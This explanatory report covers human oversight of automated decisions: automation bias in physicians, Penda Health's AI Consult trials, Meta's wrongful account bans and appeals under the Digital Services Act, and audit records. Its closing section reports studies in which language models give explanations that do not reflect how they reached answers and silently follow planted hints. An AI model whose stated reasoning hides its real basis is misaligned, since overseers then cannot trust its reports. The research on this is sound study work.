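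An organisation can remove a reviewer's authority without changing its written policy. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. Internal documents reportedly show that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built it, set a target in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff reportedly risked discipline if they missed the target, which made it risky for them to disagree with the software.

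The fallback depends on people as well as procedures. Bauer argues that people lose the ability to oversee a system when it works well, because they rarely practise correcting it. His argument is theoretical and he doesn't measure the effect, but a hospital can guard against it cheaply by having staff work some cases without the software. It should also rehearse a shift with the system switched off.

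A count of overrides is hard to interpret without an expected rate. In Plan A, about 53% of flags are wrong, so careful reviewers should reject roughly half. A reviewer who rejects 5% is almost certainly approving suspensions of innocent people. If the team's rejection rate falls from 53% to 20% in a month, either the model has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking the flags. To find out which, the platform can put accounts that specialists have already cleared back into the queue without telling the reviewers. Each reviewer handles about 780 flags a month, so 20 such test cases would add less than 3% to the workload. A hospital can run the same test on simulated patients, but it shouldn't plant false alerts among real ones.

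### When the advice is wrong

Even reviewers with time and authority may accept bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own check would have shown it to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the software did not flag.

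Recent studies of doctors disagree about how strong the effect is. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with 70.8% accuracy on their own and 82.6% with help from a language model. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Physicians resisted 92% of the wrong advice that came without a supporting citation but only 35% of the wrong advice that came with one. Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions. The 64.6% estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 51% to 78%, because wrong advice was rare.

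Pathologists were much better at resisting an AI model's mistakes in a randomised crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The trial compared their diagnoses with and without the model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist's diagnosis got worse because they adopted the mistake. Diagnoses improved with the prediction more often than they got worse.

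A likely reason for the difference is that a pathologist can check the prediction against the slide in view, while a physician who wants to check a citation has to find and read the source. *Trusting the Tool* cites supporting research, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone, and can increase it otherwise. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. The original evidence is therefore more useful to a reviewer than a fluent account of the model's reasons.

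Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. Plan A's specialists could record a provisional decision based on the posts before seeing the score. They would still know that the model had flagged the account, so the platform should mix some unflagged accounts into the queue. This takes extra minutes per case, which the staffing calculation has to include.

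### Good alerts that clinicians don't follow

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where a tool called AI Consult looks for errors while the clinician makes every decision. It runs in the background whenever the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means it found no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but she doesn't have to follow it.

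Penda reached this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The team then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history came too often, so Penda relaxed the threshold to reduce their number.

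*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. In the AI Consult group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. The physicians judged written records, so better note-taking may explain part of the improvement. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, and others work for Penda.

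*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with more sobering results. The trial assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the AI group as better, but antibiotic and malaria prescribing did not change. The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone.

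An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these decisions came after good advice, even if all 82 neutral or unsafe alerts led to unjustified decisions. Some clinicians may have known things about the patient that weren't in the record, but that is unlikely to account for so many.

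A compulsory pop-up can make clinicians look at an alert, but they may still not act on it. One remedy is to require a short written reason for rejecting the most serious alerts and have a senior clinician read a sample of the reasons each week. The frequency of alerts also matters. Red alerts appeared in 45% of visits at the start of Penda's first study and 35% by the end, which is still many interruptions. Results might differ in richer countries, and one of the trial's researchers warned in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the findings need testing where standards of care are already high.

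### Can human review make a good system worse?

If clinicians reject or dilute good advice so often, a critic can reasonably ask why they should have the last word. *AI Consilium* reviews three randomised trials that support the critic. In a 2024 trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did well in an exploratory comparison. In a 2025 trial of patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Physicians did better with either than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

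Human review can do harm when reviewers change correct outputs. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. If all errors are equally harmful, review reduces total harm only when e × c > (1 − e) × w. The lung pathology model was wrong in 2.3% of observations, so a reviewer who corrected half of its errors would still do net harm if they wrongly changed more than about 1.2% of its correct answers.

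By the same formula, review is worthwhile in Plan A, where e is 53%. Suppose specialists correct 80% of the wrong flags and mistakenly clear 10% of the right ones. They would spare about 8,000 innocent users a month and let 900 offenders go. Under the specification, 8,000 wrongful suspensions are as bad as leaving 72,000 offenders active until review. The 900 would stay active for longer, but even if each counted ten times as much, the review would prevent far more harm than it caused.

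Ben Green extended the objection to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. The policies therefore give false reassurance, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame. Green would put the burden on the agency instead, requiring it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency went ahead.

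Defenders of human review point out that the three trials used set cases, whereas a clinician on a ward can see when a patient looks worse than the record suggests. They also argue that failing to beat the AI alone is different from doing worse than it, and that someone must be able to stop a system that starts failing in a way its tests did not cover. The last argument is the strongest, but it supports giving an owner the power to halt the system more than it supports requiring a person to sign off on every output.

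The best way to settle whether human review improves a particular system's decisions is to require evidence, as Green does. Before launch, the deployer can test the system alone, the reviewers alone, and the two together on the same cases, weighting each error by the severity the specification assigns it. If the combination does best, the deployer should pay for human review. If reviewers make the results worse, the deployer should try having them decide before they see the system's output, or send them only the cases where the system is least certain. If that also fails, sampling decisions for review and offering a good appeal process would protect people better than routine approval, at least where the action is reversible. Without such a test, the reviewer may be there mainly to absorb the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

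### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act follows the "may override" design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's strengths and weaknesses, guard against automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly, reject them, and switch the system off, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. Bauer points out that a regulator will struggle to verify that overseers have these abilities. An inspector can see that a hospital assigned and trained an overseer, but neither fact establishes that she would notice a wrong output. He cites a 2023 crossover study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Results from test cases and a record of overrides would give an inspector better evidence than a training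 certificate.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires health insurers to have a person decide whether care is medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law sets no minimum time per case, but a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds cannot have considered each patient's history. The plaintiffs in the PxDx case rely on the same section of the state's health code, which they say already reserved such decisions for licensed physicians.

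Neither law is likely to apply to Plan A, because SB 1120 covers health insurance, and content moderation probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class. The platform would have to write the approval rule, the ten minutes and the monthly test cases into its own specification, where the safety committee can check them.

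## Giving affected people a way to appeal

In the invented Plan A, specialists who corrected 80% of the wrong flags would still suspend about 2,000 innocent people a month. Reviewing those accounts for longer may not help, because the evidence that would clear someone is often outside the account. The swimming coach can get a letter from his club, and a parent can explain who the child in the bath is. An appeal lets them present this evidence to someone who can act on it.

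### The steps in order

In a working version of Plan A, the coach's appeal would go like this:

1. **Notice.** The platform tells him about the suspension as soon as it takes effect, by email as well as in the app, which he can no longer open.
2. **Specific reason.** The message names the clause he is supposed to have broken and identifies the posts, for example "three photographs from a swimming competition, posted on 6 June".
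3. **Automation.** It tells him that a model flagged the account and whether a specialist confirmed the flag.
4. **Context.** He can write an explanation and attach documents.
5. **A new reviewer.** A specialist who took no part in the first decision judges the posts and his explanation before seeing the model's score or her colleague's conclusion.
6. **Time limit.** She decides within 48 hours. If she is late, the case goes to the vice-president for child safety.
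7. **Restoration.** If he wins, the platform returns the account with its messages and followers, deletes the strike and, if it reported him to the authorities, tells them that it has withdrawn the accusation.
8. **Correction.** The engineering lead finds out why the model flagged him and looks for other people it flagged for the same reason.

A failure early in this sequence undermines the later steps. If the platform doesn't say which photographs it objects to, the coach may use his one appeal to defend the wrong ones. The platform also has to keep the account's data until the appeal is over, since it can't restore what it has deleted.

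When a platform explains a decision precisely, it can teach offenders what to avoid, but naming the post reveals neither the model's threshold nor the signals it relied on. Under Plan A, the platform should withhold the reason only where the law requires it or the police ask in writing, and the head of policy should sign each exception and give it an end date. The notice should describe possibly illegal images without including copies.

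Restoring an account on appeal requires an identity check, because thieves also try to gain access to accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026.

### Account bans at Meta in 2026

Amy Kline, a private tutor, and Mackenzie Blake, a student who sometimes works at a preschool, lost their Instagram accounts over alleged child exploitation. They told WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, that Meta never clearly explained what they had done wrong. Blake says Meta cited "privacy and security reasons" for not telling her. Both women regained their accounts after the station contacted Meta, which did not answer its request for comment.

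Other users received answers to their appeals that they could not use. Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers, learned in March that Meta had flagged their accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. Jasmine Ault of Toronto told CBC News that Meta closed her case within minutes and never told her which rule she had broken, according to TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'*. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Toronto woman says Meta won't let her talk to a human* that Ault could reach only AI chatbots.

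The evidence for these accounts varies a good deal.

| Case | Confirmed by Meta's statements, messages or actions | User's account, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "No Kings" protest accounts, United States | Meta said that an automated action in October was an error | Whether Meta suppressed the protest, as critics claim |
| Hanson, Portugal | Meta refused the appeal and any further review | Whether a person read the appeal |
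| Kline and Blake, United States | Meta restored both accounts | What Meta told them, and which posts set off the bans |
| Jane Ross-Davie, New Zealand | Meta says it has reactivated her account | That the trigger was her toddler running around at the beach |
| Ault, Canada | No explanation from Meta | Why Meta banned her, and whether a person read the appeal |

The clearest case is Meta's removal of content linked to the "No Kings" movement. A Meta spokesman quoted in The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) attributed the mistake to a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour. The Oversight Board said that such accounts should have been in cross-check, a Meta programme that would probably have prevented the error.

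Restoring an account after a journalist calls is weaker evidence of a moderation mistake, because a company may do it to end bad publicity. Ault's ban may not have been a moderation mistake at all. She found suspicious login attempts and suspects a hacker, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had seized them. In a case like hers, a classifier could correctly flag the content while the platform wrongly blames the account's owner. An appeal can correct that error only if it accepts evidence about who controlled the account.

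FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026), a report from the broadcaster RNZ, describes how Meta suspended the accounts of Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach, and Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer. Ross-Davie says she learned why after nine months, having tried formal appeals, a paid subscription, a legal demand letter and messages to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Meta suspended McDowall's account under its rule against exploiting people for profit, and he thinks a post seeking a paid babysitter was the cause. Meta kept charging him for advertisements he could no longer pause, NZ$1,319.39 in all, so a suspension should also stop the billing.

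New Zealand's business ministry has in effect become a channel for appeals to Meta. In just over a year, it forwarded 457 matters from about 192 people and businesses, but Meta, citing privacy, would not tell it how many accounts had been restored. When RNZ asked about five users, Meta replied that it had reactivated all their accounts, but two of the five said they were still locked out.

Nobody outside Meta can say how many bans were wrong. Nearly 67,000 people have signed a petition against wrongful bans, but signing it doesn't show that a person was wrongly banned. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns at Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, though the number may have risen because more people had heard of the group and reported to it.

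#### Meta's promise and its replies

In March 2026, when Meta announced its move to more advanced AI moderation, it said people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, such as appeals of disabled accounts. Meta did not promise that a person would read each appeal, since someone who designs the appeal software or checks a sample of its decisions could be said to play a key role. Outsiders could test the commitment if Meta said which category of staff would decide every such appeal and published how long they take.

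In November 2026, some Meta employees told The Guardian that layoffs had cut certain moderation groups by half or two-thirds, leaving "skeleton teams". They also said that automated tools handle nuance badly, especially outside English, and that affected users have few ways to appeal. These accounts are anonymous and don't show who read any particular appeal, but they make it more important for Meta to publish how many people review appeals.

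Meta mainly defends the new systems by claiming that they make 13% fewer mistakes than people. A spokesman also told the New York Times that older tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence about the new models' accuracy, but they are still evidence of a problem with the appeals, which failed regardless of which tool made the first decision.

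Meta has since responded only in part. In October, it did not tell RNZ whether it would adopt the fair-appeal principles that the Oversight Board published in June with its first account-ban decision. It has referred another ban to the Board, which announced the case on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The account had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. A human reviewer judged the picture, and the user never appealed, so the case is a poor test of Ault's and Hanson's complaints. The Board still has not published a case in which an innocent person lost an account and then lost an automated appeal.

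### What European law requires

The Hansons live in Portugal, so they have rights that Ault and Kline lack. Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes content or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the rule and why it applies, any use of automation to find the content or make the decision, and the ways to challenge the decision. Ault reportedly received only a message that the account "doesn't follow our rules", which would fall well short of these requirements.

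Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay, give reasons for its answer and tell the user about out-of-court settlement. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* also says that qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints and that platforms may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means". If Meta's reply to the Hansons said only that no further review was possible, it left out the option of out-of-court settlement, which Meta had to mention.

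Article 20 is less clear about how much a person must do. The more natural reading is that a person takes part in each decision, because the ban on relying solely on automation applies to "the decisions". A platform might still argue that supervising the software and sampling its results is enough. Plan A avoids this argument by having a specialist decide every appeal. A similar rule applies to help desks under Article 12, where users must be able to choose a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools (copy of the Act at Hannes Snellman, *Chapter III*).

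Articles 17 and 20 don't fully cover the eight steps. They don't require a different reviewer for the appeal, they require a "timely" answer without setting a number of days, and they don't require the platform to fix the system that made the mistake. A plan that only follows these articles could send the coach's complaint back to the reviewer who took less than a minute to approve his suspension.

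The European Commission has pursued Meta mainly over whether users can give context in their appeals. It opened proceedings in April 2024 and provisionally found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. On 30 November 2026 it closed this part of the case by accepting commitments that are now legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content.

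Meta avoided a possible EU fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover by committing to change Facebook and Instagram. In Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*, a spokesperson says the changes give EU users "more detailed appeal options". These should help people who need to submit evidence, such as a coach with a letter from his club. But the evidence will help only if someone competent reads it, and the reported commitments cover what users can send, not who decides their appeals.

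### An outside appeal, and why it often stalls

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body. Platforms must engage with it in good faith but don't have to follow its decisions. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

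| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share in which the centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

The small number of account cases is the most worrying figure. More than 5,000 eligible users had challenged a suspension, but the centre could examine fewer than 3% of their cases. It asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and usually the platform can't or won't provide it. Sometimes the platform says it can't find the post, or sends the user's profile description instead. The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said in Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* that platforms often cite "operational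 limitations". He left it to regulators to judge whether this breaks the law.

If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of its decisions. In these cases nobody has examined the dispute, and the platform can ignore the result. The centre doesn't consistently learn whether platforms carry out its decisions, and it hears every week from users who feel the process has failed them. Decisions of all kinds took 65 days on average, which is a long time for someone whose income depends on the account.

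The process can work well when a platform does cooperate. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech and sent the centre the post. The post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, so the centre recommended restoring it and removing the strike. TikTok reported that it had done both.

The coach could not use the centre because it doesn't take cases about child sexual abuse material. It also excludes cases about hacked accounts, so Rodney's case would be ineligible on both grounds. He would need a court or another certified body that accepts such cases. The people a platform accuses of the worst conduct may therefore have the fewest places to appeal, so the platform's own appeal process has to be better to make up for it.

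### What a reversal rate can show

The centre disagreed with the platforms in 59% of the cases it examined, in 35% of those about accounts, and in 88% of all decisions if the defaults are included. None of these figures measures how often moderation decisions are wrong, because users choose which decisions to challenge and platforms influence which cases the centre can examine. If platforms send the posts that are easiest to defend, 35% is too low an estimate even for the suspensions that users disputed.

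Plan A has the same problem. After review by specialists, the platform would suspend about 10,100 accounts a month, of which 2,000 (20%) belong to innocent users. Suppose half of the innocent users appeal and the appeal reviewers never make a mistake. If a tenth of the 8,100 offenders also appeal, the reviewers reverse 1,000 of 1,810 suspensions, or 55%. If all the offenders appeal because they have nothing to lose, the reviewers reverse 1,000 of 9,100, or 11%. In both cases, the original decisions are equally accurate and 1,000 innocent users never appeal.

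In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, its tool for predicting rehabilitation stays. They allege that the insurer relied on the tool to cut off care for elderly people, overriding their doctors. They put the tool's error rate at 90% because, they say, patients win about nine in ten appeals, and they allege that UnitedHealth kept using it because only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

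Even if both of the families' figures are right, they don't show that 90% of denials are wrong. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. At least 180 denials would therefore be wrong, but the 99,800 that nobody appealed could include almost no mistakes or a great many. The 0.2% appeal rate doesn't show that patients are satisfied either, because a patient may be too ill to appeal, may not know that she can, or may go home because her family can't pay for the bed while she waits. To find the real error rate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed.

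In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The contract claim concerns whether UnitedHealth let software make decisions that its policy documents said clinicians would make. The court has not found that the tool was inaccurate, and the families could win the contract claim even if the tool's error rate is never established.

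### Repairing the system as well as the case

Even when almost every appeal succeeds, the error that caused the removals can go uncorrected. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a media matching bank, a set of images that Meta's software automatically detects and acts on. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake. According to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision, 215 people had appealed removals caused by this entry and 98% of them had won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

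Meta's reviewers had therefore heard the same objection from about 210 people and agreed with each of them separately. Each successful appeal restored only one post, while the software kept removing new copies. People who didn't appeal got no remedy. The Board recommended that Meta reassess images in the bank when they attract many appeals and many of those succeed.

A deployer can make this automatic. In Plan A, three successful appeals against the same stored image could stop the model from acting on that image until the head of policy reviews it. With a classifier, the cause is harder to isolate, but specialists can label each reversed case with a reason, such as "sports photograph". The engineering lead can then search for other suspensions that fit, and the platform should reopen those cases without waiting for users to complain. Some of the reopened cases will involve actual offenders,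 so a specialist should decide each one rather than the software.

### Patients who don't know that software was involved

The Hansons at least knew that they had lost their accounts. A patient may not know that software moved her scan down a list, drafted her notes or suggested her discharge date, and if she doesn't know, she can't challenge it. She can request her records and ask the hospital or insurer whether software contributed to a decision, what it recommended and who checked it, but she won't think to ask if she has no reason to suspect software was involved.

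Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care, normally no later than the day they first provide the service. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A doctor who only skims a draft may therefore exempt the clinic from disclosing AI use, even though the patient would benefit from knowing about it when the check was hurried.

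The EU AI Act will require deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, and will give some of those people a right to an explanation. Both rules apply only to uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and not to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. A patient might therefore not learn under either rule that such a device read their X-ray.

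A hospital can inform patients at little cost by using the letter or discharge summary to state that software contributed to a decision, name the clinician who made it and give a telephone number for questions. A general poster in the waiting room is much less useful, because patients can't learn from it whether software affected their own care. When an insurer refuses to cover care, its notice should also explain how to get a fast appeal and whether the insurer will pay for care during the appeal.

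### Scale, spam and who gets a human reviewer

Platforms object that they can't give everyone this treatment. A spammer can create hundreds of accounts a second with a script and could use software to write a plausible appeal for each, while a human reviewer needs several minutes per case. Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, address this problem in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*. They propose requiring human review before a permanent ban only for "established, human-administered accounts". On this view, people earn procedural protection by putting effort into an account, and platforms may still ban automated accounts in bulk.

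The proposal protects almost everyone in this section's Meta cases, including Ault, whose Facebook profile was 20 years old. It also concentrates expensive work on the cases where a mistake destroys the most. EFF, a US digital rights group, goes further and wants human moderators to decide all appeals promptly. That would be fairer if platforms could afford it, but a queue full of machine-written appeals would delay the innocent users the rule is meant to help.

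Account age is sometimes a poor guide, though. A teenager's first account is new, and so is one that someone opens after a wrongful ban. Criminals also hijack or buy old accounts. When an accusation is as serious as Plan A's, its severity should matter more than the account's history, and anyone who can show that a real person is behind the account should get a human reviewer. This is compatible with Skeadas and colleagues' recommendation that every disabled account have a clear appeal process, ideally with human review.

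Plan A would produce a manageable number of appeals because suspensions for child exploitation are far rarer than removals of spam. If half of the 10,100 suspended users appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, the platform would need about 13 full-time reviewers, or 26 if everyone appealed. A company that scans 100 million accounts a month should be able to pay them. European law already makes some allowance for spam. Article 17 doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, and platforms can temporarily stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones.

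Charging for access to a person is a worse way to limit demand than checking identity. According to SmarterArticles, which cites CBC's reporting, Ault paid US$14.99 for a Meta subscription hoping to reach a person, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. McDowall paid NZ$72 to speak to a human agent and says Meta blocked him after he raised his case five times. When a company sells support to people it has wrongly banned, it earns money from its own mistakes. An identity check would keep out most scripts without that conflict of interest, but the platform would need to delete the documents afterwards and offer another route to people who can't safely hand them over, such as dissidents or survivors of abuse.

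## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

When the swimming coach in the invented Plan A wins his appeal, the engineering lead has to find out why the model flagged him. She can do that only if the platform kept the right information on the day it suspended him. By the time she looks, the coach may have deleted the photographs, her team may have installed a new model, and the specialist who approved the suspension will have handled hundreds of other flags.

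An audit trail is good enough if someone from outside the team can pick a decision and reconstruct it from the records alone, without asking an engineer what probably happened. The records need to show what input the system received, which version and threshold were running, what the system produced, who saw the output, what that person did and what followed.

### What to record

The table applies the test to the coach and to an invented hospital patient.

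| Field | Coach's suspension, Plan A (invented) | Sepsis alert (invented) | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Account number; flagged 7 June, 21:14 | Patient number; scored at 02:41 | Which decision is this? |
| Inputs | Copies of three photographs and their captions | Pulse 118, temperature 38.4°C, blood pressure 96/58, no lactate result yet | Was the mistake in the data or in the model? |
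| Version | Model 1.0, specification 1.0 | Model version 2, trained on the hospital's own records | Had anyone tested the system that decided this case? |
| Threshold | 90% | 9 out of 100 | Did the software act only where its owner had allowed it to? |
| Output | 93% | 12 out of 100; alert raised | Was the case borderline? |
| Display | Specialist saw the photographs without their captions | Nurse opened the alert at 02:58 | Could this person have noticed the mistake? |
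| Human action | Approved after 42 seconds; no reason written | Dismissed at 02:59: "already on antibiotics" | Did anyone check, and why did they decide as they did? |
| What followed | Suspended 21:31; appeal won 10 June; cause labelled "sports photograph" | Blood cultures at 06:10, intensive care at 07:30 | Was the decision right, and did anyone repair the damage? |

The coach's record shows more than one failure. The specialist decided in 42 seconds, and she never saw the captions, which named the competition. Without the display field, an investigator would probably blame her alone.

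The record has to include copies of the model's inputs, because the originals change. Suppose a nurse drew the sepsis patient's blood at 02:30 and the laboratory returned a high lactate, a warning sign of sepsis, at 03:20. The chart may file the result under 02:30. Anyone who opens it a month later would think the model had failed to account for a result that it never received. *AI Accountability Matrix*, a template for deployers, lists ten minimum records, including the version, the reviewer and the final outcome, but leaves out the threshold and what the reviewer saw. It also accepts an "input summary or reference ID" instead of a copy, though a reference is enough only if it leads to something that nobody can edit.

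The log should also cover cases in which the system did nothing. If a hospital records only its alerts, it can't investigate why the model missed a patient's sepsis, because it won't know whether the score was just below the threshold, far below it or missing.

Human moderators also leave gaps in their records. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined 3.7 million comments in 24 Reddit communities and found an interpretable reason for the moderation of only 594,000, or 16%. Those reasons were worded in 29,000 different ways. A short list of standard reasons, with space for a sentence of free text, would make reasons easier for moderators to give and for others to compare.

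The deployer can run the test as a drill each quarter on 20 randomly chosen decisions, including some that the system did not flag. Even if all 20 pass, up to about 14% of the records could plausibly be incomplete, so the drill is worth repeating after a clean result.

### Why a later explanation is weaker evidence

An investigator can check the note the nurse typed at 02:59, "already on antibiotics", against the drug chart. If someone asks her for her reason a month later, she will know how the case ended and may honestly remember a better reason than the one she had.

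Even a reason that a language model produces at the time of a decision may not be the real one. Many models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a chain of thought faithful only if the steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them and they leave out nothing critical. The paper cites a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, its explanation described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying.

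*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. For each reasoning step, the model had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers blanked out those words, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In a second experiment, they added a false hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", and the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

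The first result is weaker than it looks because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that uses one clue could still reach the right answer without it. The hints are more worrying for record-keeping, because a referral letter that names the wrong disease could influence a model in the same way. The log would then contain a plausible medical argument that doesn't mention the letter.

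Some evidence is more favorable to models' stated reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which the stated reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem. Barez and colleagues mention a warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. Afolabi and colleagues tried to bias the models by always putting the right answer in the same position, which had worked on older models, but it had almost no effect. Newer models may do better still, but a deployer can't assume they will.

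An accurate model can still give explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 medical exam questions, explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore recommends scoring faithfulness separately from correctness and completeness.

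Moderation has the same problem. *Policy Over Purpose* points out that when the prompt supplies the definitions, a model can produce a fluent justification just by asserting that a post does or doesn't meet them. A log of such assertions would look like careful enforcement. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tracked models' refusals over time, treats the reasons the models give as language they learned to use in training.

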